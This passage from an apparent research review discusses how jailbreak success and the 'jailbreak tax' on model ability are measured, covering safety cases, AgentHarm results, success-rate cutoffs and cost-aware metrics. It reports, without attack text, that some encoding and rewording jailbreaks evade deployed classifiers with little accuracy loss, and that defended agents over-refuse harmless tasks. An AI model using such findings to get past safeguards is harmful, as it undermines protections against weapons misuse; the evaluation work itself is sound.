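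Five of the ten strategies also use a second message that gives the answer options in plain text, so a model that misread the question could still pick a likely option. One of these five, which asks the model to write out the decoded question, ranked first most often. In a real attack, a classifier might read that decoded text and block it. Jailbreaks that encode requests may therefore reduce accuracy more in practice than the published figures suggest.

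### What this means for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) made a safety case for the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. It assumed that a person without specialist training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a chemical or biological weapon. The main danger was therefore a publicly known jailbreak that worked on most questions and left the model's abilities largely intact.

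Worse answers supported this argument in two ways. First, they kept many jailbreaks out of the most dangerous class. A companion document, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes jailbreaks that greatly reduce a model's capabilities as "unlikely to uplift a threat actor". Second, Anthropic expected jailbreaks in the dangerous class to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and it treated some loss of quality as reducing the risk further.

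Part of the evidence came from a public contest with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Passing answers earned about 69% as many rubric points as a helpful-only model's answers. This is weak evidence about the best answers a jailbreak could produce because participants moved on once they had passed, as Anthropic points out. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the helpful-only ones.

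A small trial gives better evidence and comes close to measuring the uplift from a jailbreak. Anthropic recruited 24 people with a scientific or technical background but no experience in biology, and divided them into three equal groups. One group had only internet search, another also had a helpful-only model, and the last had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Participants had up to 16 hours to write a plan for obtaining a virus, and biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

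The group with the helpful-only model did significantly better than the other two, and the group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only the internet. This jailbreak seems to have made the model much less useful. But with only eight people in each group, a moderate benefit could easily go undetected, and technical problems disrupted the jailbreak group, which got an extra day to make up for them. Anthropic warns against applying the result to other jailbreaks.

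The findings of Zhu and colleagues make that warning more important, because a jailbreak that ruins one model's answers may barely affect its successor's. They conclude that a safety case for a leading model shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making its answers worse. Anyone assessing the risk should assume that a jailbroken model can help as much as an unguarded one, unless tests of that model, jailbreak and task show otherwise.

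This advice holds even if the average loss is large, because attackers can choose which jailbreak to use. One attack evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers on at least 92% of 25 forbidden biology prompts and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. Some complex encodings also evaded them more than half the time, but reduced accuracy by about a third, and most of the other jailbreaks rarely evaded the classifiers. A developer can rely on worse answers for protection only if every jailbreak that works substantially reduces accuracy.

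If jailbreaks do greatly reduce a model's ability on long tasks, as the agent experiment suggests, a developer who follows this advice and ignores the reduction will overestimate the risk and may block more legitimate work than necessary. Testing each jailbreak separately avoids both overestimating and underestimating the risk, but it takes more effort.

Under a draft severity scale from Anthropic, assessors rate each cybersecurity jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first rating goes down if only some of the outputs work and the attacker needs expert knowledge to tell which ones do. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools goes into the lowest category, however reliably it gets past the safeguards.

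## How score distributions and success rates can be compared

Most jailbreak studies reduce hundreds of scored responses to one average or one percentage. If one jailbreak has a higher average than another, it may get past the safeguard more often or draw better answers, or the researchers may have tested it on easier prompts or scored its responses more leniently. The individual scores can often show which of these happened.

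### The shape of the scores

Usefulness scores rarely cluster around their average. A refusal scores zero, so a guarded model that receives plain forbidden prompts gets mostly zeros and perhaps a few higher scores. An unguarded model answers nearly everything, so most of its scores are above zero. A jailbroken model gets zeros on the prompts it still refuses and a range of scores on the prompts it answers. Some answers may be so poor that they also score zero.

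An average score can describe a response that the model rarely gives. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) tested language models as agents that carry out harmful tasks, such as fraud, with simulated tools. Each task has its own checks, such as whether the agent used the right tools in the right order, and an agent that passes only some of them gets partial credit. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o averaged 48.4%. But it refused 48.9% of the tasks and averaged 90.1% on the others, so probably few of its scores were near 48%.

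Few papers publish score distributions. Andriushchenko and colleagues plot the scores of two jailbroken models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. No published histogram seems to compare a guarded, a jailbroken and an unguarded model on the same forbidden prompts, so the three shapes described above are inferred from how the scores work.

Averages are easier to find. In the 2024 tests by Souly and colleagues, the best jailbreak overall averaged between 0.72 and 0.74 on three guarded models. Most of the others did far worse, and only two of the 37 averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o. Taking the best jailbreak for each prompt raises the averages to between 0.95 and 0.99, but an attacker would have to try all 37 and recognise the best answer to get those results. These higher averages are probably a little inflated, because picking the highest of 37 scores favours responses that the judge overrated.

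### The answered share and the quality of the answers

As with StrongREJECT, an average in which refusals score zero is the answered share times the average score of the answers. Here is an invented example with the same prompts in each row:

| Model | Share answered | Average score of the answers | Average over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded, plain prompts | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Guarded, jailbroken | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
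| Unguarded | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.686 |

The jailbreak more than doubles the overall average, although the typical answer gets worse. A reader who saw only the last column might think the jailbreak improved the answers.

The same split can be used to compare the jailbroken model with the unguarded one. The jailbroken model's average score is 0.28/0.686, or about 41%, of the unguarded model's. This is the product of 0.80/0.98 (82%) for the share answered and 0.35/0.70 (50%) for quality. Overcoming nearly all the remaining refusals without improving the answers would raise the jailbroken average only to 0.98 × 0.35 = 0.34. Making the answers as good as the unguarded model's without reducing refusals would raise it to 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. The model's remaining protection therefore comes mostly from the poor quality of its answers, which a different jailbreak might not cause.

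Andriushchenko and colleagues published the figures needed for this comparison. They also wrote a harmless version of every task, to measure what the agent can do when it has little reason to refuse. These are the results for two models from 2024:

| Model | Tasks refused | Average, all tasks | Average, tasks not refused | Average, harmless versions not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 48.9% | 48.4% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
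| GPT-4o, jailbroken | 13.6% | 72.7% | 84.2% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain | 85.2% | 13.5% | 91.0% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jailbroken | 16.7% | 68.7% | 81.9% | 82.0% |

As in the invented example, the overall averages rise while the averages for tasks not refused fall. The product rule is only approximate here, because an agent can complete part of a task and then refuse to continue. For plain GPT-4o, the product is 51.1% × 90.1% = 46.0%, slightly below the published 48.4%. With A for the share not refused, Q for the average score on those tasks and R for the average score on refused tasks, the full formula is

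average = A × Q + (1 − A) × R

R, the average score on refused tasks, can matter a great deal. In a second kind of attack, which changed how the models used their tools, Claude 3 Opus refused 84.5% of the tasks but averaged 29.5% overall. The published figures imply that its refused tasks averaged about 20%, so counting them as zeros would have removed more than half of its total harm score.

### The prompts that get through

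With the jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the tasks it didn't refuse, about the same as its 82.0% average on the harmless versions, so the jailbreak doesn't appear to have reduced its ability. Its score without the jailbreak was higher, at 91.0%, but that figure covers only the few tasks it didn't refuse, and it was probably better than usual at those.

This is a selection effect, and it can create or hide a jailbreak tax. Suppose a test has 50 easy problems, which the unguarded model solves 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it solves 50% of the time. Its accuracy on the whole test is 70%. A jailbreak gets the guarded model to answer 40 of the easy problems and 10 of the hard ones, and doesn't damage its ability at all. The accuracy on the answered problems is

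(40 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.50) / 50 = 82%

Compared with the 70% baseline, the tax is (70 − 82)/70, or about −17%. The model's ability has not changed, but the negative tax makes it seem better at maths after the jailbreak. If the jailbreak had instead got the model to answer 10 easy problems and 40 hard ones, the same ability would have given an accuracy of 58% and a tax of about +17%.

A matched baseline fixes this by scoring the unguarded model only on the problems that the jailbroken model answered. The unguarded model would score 82% on those 50 problems in the first case and 58% in the second, so the tax would correctly be zero in both.

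Nikolić and colleagues calculated jailbroken accuracy on only the answered questions and baseline accuracy on all of them, so their results could contain this error. But the error can't explain their largest losses, such as the fall from 93.9% to about 8% on the school maths problems. Suppose the model answered only a fifth of the problems under that rewording attack, including every problem the original model got wrong. The original model would still have solved about 70% of that fifth, and a fall from 70% to 8% is a relative loss of about 88%.

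The findings of little or no loss are less certain. The attack that placed many examples before the request got through on fewer than 20% of the biology questions, and the original model got 20.8% of all the biology questions wrong. The original model's accuracy on the questions that got through could therefore have been anything from 0% to 100%. Either extreme is very unlikely, but if those questions were somewhat easier than average, the comparison could hide a real loss.

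Matching is also limited because it requires an unguarded model, and two jailbreaks that get through on different prompts will have different baselines. To compare them directly, researchers would have to use only the prompts that both got through on, and there may be few of these. Zhu and colleagues avoided the selection problem by calculating accuracy over the whole test with and without each jailbreak, but this measure doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong answers.

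Averages for answered prompts are also unreliable when a model answers few prompts. Andriushchenko and colleagues kept part of their test private and ran some models on both parts. Without a jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 91.0% on the public tasks it didn't refuse and 37.4% on the private ones. The refusal rates imply that these averages come from only about 39 and 35 tasks, many of them variants of each other. With the jailbreak, the model carried out most of the tasks, and the averages were 81.9% and 80.7%. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness. It reports that all the harmful requests a small Mistral model acted on led to harm, but there were only 23, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 85.7% to 100%.

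### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often report an attack success rate (ASR) without specifying what it estimates. They want each study to state what counts as a success, what population of harmful requests the test prompts represent, what the attacker knows and can do, and how the study combines several attempts into one result. These choices define the true probability of success that the rate is meant to estimate.

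They hold that two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions:

- Conceptual coherence: the two true probabilities must be worth comparing, because they answer the same question. A medical trial that compared survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had.
- Measurement validity: each rate must be an accurate estimate of its true probability. Unsuitable prompts and judges that make mistakes can both prevent this.

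One example is an earlier study that compared two attacks on a Llama 2 model. The first varied the settings that control how the model picks its words, and had an attack success rate of 0.89. The second added text found by gradient search, and had a rate of 0.31. The study concluded that the first attack was more effective. But the researchers generated 392 responses per prompt for that attack and selected the most promising, so 0.89 estimates how often the best of 392 attempts succeeds. They generated only one response per prompt for the second attack, so its rate estimates how often a single attempt succeeds.

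Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 49 responses to each prompt at each setting. The average success rate for a single response stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success rose with temperature. Their histograms of each prompt's chance of success show that at higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, but more went from practically no chance to a small one, which can be enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

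Repeated attempts can account for much of an attack's apparent strength. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain prompts to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In a large earlier study that allowed about as many attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model. The comparison is rough because the judges differed, but it suggests that a new jailbreak should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

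Their example for the second condition has two systems, each with a true jailbreak success rate of 50%. A judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet it measures success rates of 60% and 46%. This would happen if the judge counted 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes for one system, but 76% and 16% for the other. Because equal accuracy doesn't make measured rates comparable, researchers need to check how often the judge misses successes and how often it accepts failures for every system and jailbreak they compare.

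Prompts can also make a success rate invalid. Some of the 160 "harmful" prompts ask for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that only one of the ten prompts on political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model answered it.

The conditions also apply to average scores. In the AgentHarm tests, jailbroken GPT-4o averaged 70.7% per attempt at one temperature setting, but 83.7% when the researchers kept its best score from five attempts. Neither condition applies to a tester who only wants to show that a safeguard can fail.

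### What a cutoff hides

Researchers convert graded scores to a success rate by choosing a cutoff and counting the responses that reach it. Suppose jailbreak A gets an answer to each of ten prompts, and the judge rates every answer 3 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness. Each answer then has a StrongREJECT score of 0.5. Jailbreak B gets five perfect answers and five refusals.

| Rule | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
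|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Success if the score is above 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Success if the score is at least 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Success if the score is above 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

Researchers use all three cutoffs. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) counts any score above 0 as a failure of the model and keeps "at least 0.5" as a stricter test. Jailbreak A always succeeds if the cutoff is "at least 0.5" but never does if it is "above 0.5".

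The simplest check is to calculate the success rate at more than one cutoff. *Before Retrieval Begins* counts a response as harmful if it scores at least 3 out of 5, which includes some content that is only related to the request. The paper therefore also calculates the rate at a cutoff of 4, which counts only explicitly prohibited content.

A fuller solution is to report the share of responses that reach each possible score. StrongREJECT scores rise in steps of one-eighth, so there are eight such shares above zero, and their average equals the average score:

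average score = (1/8) × Σₖ (share of responses scoring at least k/8), for k = 1 to 8

The share of responses that reach the cutoff is 100% for jailbreak A up to a score of 0.5 and 0% beyond it, while for B it is 50% at every cutoff. Because the two curves cross, the ranking depends on the cutoff. If one jailbreak's curve were never below the other's, it would rank at least as high at every cutoff and on the average, so the researchers' choice of rule could not reverse the ranking.

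When a task is all or nothing, the share of responses that pass a cutoff is more informative than the average score, provided that the cutoff reflects what the task needs and isn't just the middle of the scale. Two half-finished bread recipes have the same average score as one complete recipe and one empty response, even though the half-finished recipes may not produce any bread.

### Separate numbers in practice

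Several tests of agents now report refusals separately. *SafeArena* (2025), a test of agents that use websites, reports how often each agent completes harmful tasks and how often it refuses them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed fewer harmful tasks than the other agents, partly because it refused 57.6% of the direct requests. Without the refusal rate, a reader might have concluded that it was worse at using websites.

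*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) uses AgentHarm's graded score along with its refusal mark to distinguish attacks that work from those that reduce refusals but also make the agent less capable. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses the full set of AgentHarm scores to test defences. Every defence it tested made agents refuse more of the harmless tasks. The gap between the average score on all harmless tasks and the average on those not refused suggests that much of the lost performance came from these refusals rather than failed attempts.

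Another method is to plot two measurements against each other, with one point per jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues plot how often each jailbreak evades Anthropic's classifiers against how much ability the model loses. The most dangerous jailbreaks combine high evasion with little loss, and only one automated attack is in that corner of the plot for all three models. The next-best attack evaded the classifiers 84% of the time on two of the models, with a loss of 10% to 14%. Ranking the attacks by either measurement alone would not show that one attack was ahead on both.

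Such a plot is easy to overinterpret because Zhu and colleagues measured evasion on harmful prompts and ability on harmless ones. They also counted any exchange the classifier didn't block as an evasion, so the count could include responses in which the model itself refused. Multiplying the evasion and ability numbers would give a rough guess at how much useful help an attacker gets, but nobody graded the answers that got past the classifier.

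### Attempts and settings

Success rates also leave out how much effort an attack took. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a cost-aware rate, on the grounds that every call to the target model gives the company that runs it another chance to notice the attack. Let S be 1 if the attack on a prompt succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, K the number of calls after the first, and N the maximum number of such calls. The score for the prompt is

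Z = max(0, S − c × (K/N)²)

and the cost-aware rate is the average of Z over all prompts. The researchers set c to 0.2, so a success scores 1 if it took one call and 0.8 if it used up the whole allowance. They tested three attacks on small open models, with 100 prompts:

| Target model | Gradient search: ASR → cost-aware | Rewording: ASR → cost-aware | Persuasion, one call: both |
|---|---|---|---|
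| Vicuna | 54.0% → 45.3% | 17.0% → 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral | 46.0% → 39.0% | 31.0% → 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr | 53.0% → 45.1% | 60.0% → 48.0% | 60.8% |

The cost-aware rates for rewording are exactly 80% of the ordinary ones because the attack used all its 20 rounds every time, so the new metric doesn't show which prompts were harder for this attack. The penalty also seems to depend on each attack's own allowance, which was 250 rounds for gradient search. Nineteen extra calls would reduce a rewording attack's score by the full 20% but a gradient search's score by only about 0.1%. This difference doesn't fit the metric's stated purpose very well, since a monitor presumably has as many chances to notice 19 calls from one attack as from the other.

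The choice of c can also change which method ranks higher. On the Mistral model, rewording beats persuasion by 31% to 25% on the ordinary rate but loses by 24.8% to 25.0% on the cost-aware rate. With c at 0.19 instead of 0.2, rewording would lead on both. Menon and Cheng recommend publishing both rates, which at least lets readers see how large the penalty is. Plotting the success rate against the number of calls would show the same trade-off without requiring a choice of penalty.

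Many attacks also have settings, such as the wording of an instruction or the number of rounds, and papers often report only the success rate for the best setting. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) recommend reporting the best rate, the mean over all the settings tested, and the share of prompts on which at least one setting worked. For nine versions of a rewording attack on a Mistral model, the best rate was 69%, the mean was 39.7%, and at least one version worked on 88% of prompts. For 36 versions of an encoding attack on the same model, the corresponding figures were 81%, 15.9% and 100%.

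The best rate therefore overstates how well a typical version works and understates how many prompts are vulnerable. The mean depends on which settings the researchers include. The nine rewording versions combine three instructions with one, two or three rounds, and if only the three-round versions count, the mean rises from 39.7% to 59%. The combined share grows with every version tried, partly because each version adds another attempt and another chance for the judge to make a mistake. It is useful to a developer who wants to know which prompts need attention, but two attacks can be compared on it only if they had similar numbers of attempts.

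### One number or several

The best argument for a single score is that people have to make decisions, such as a developer who needs to rank two safeguards to choose between them. Choosing the score in advance also prevents researchers from publishing several measurements and highlighting the most favorable one in the abstract.

A combined score has to settle how much one kind of failure matters compared with another, and its formula may do so without any good reason. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* combines an agent's score on harmless tasks, B, with its score on harmful ones, H, by taking the harmonic mean of B and 1 − H:

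2 × B × (1 − H) / (B + 1 − H)

An agent that refuses everything sensibly gets zero. A defence that leaves the agent with B = 0.60 and H = 0.10 gets the same score, 0.72, as one that leaves it with B = 0.90 and H = 0.40, although the second allows four times as much harmful work. The second might be the better choice for an agent that books restaurants, but hardly anyone would choose it for one with access to a biology laboratory.

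Reporting the share of harmful requests answered separately from the answers' scores also helps a developer decide what to fix. A model that answers a large share needs better refusal training or a better classifier, even if low scores on its answers indicate some protection for now. Separate reporting can also help catch a judge's mistakes. In AgentHarm, the harm score doesn't depend on the refusal judge, so if that judge wrongly recorded refusals, high scores for harmful work would help reveal the error.

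The case for reporting several numbers is stronger, mainly because readers can combine separate results themselves but can't recover them from a combined number. For each attempt, researchers could release the prompt's identifier, whether the response was marked as a refusal, its score, and the unguarded model's score on the same prompt, all without publishing harmful text. Chouldechova and colleagues found that problems with comparisons often can't be corrected afterwards unless the original experimenters kept records this detailed. They had to run new experiments for their paper because the existing records were not enough.
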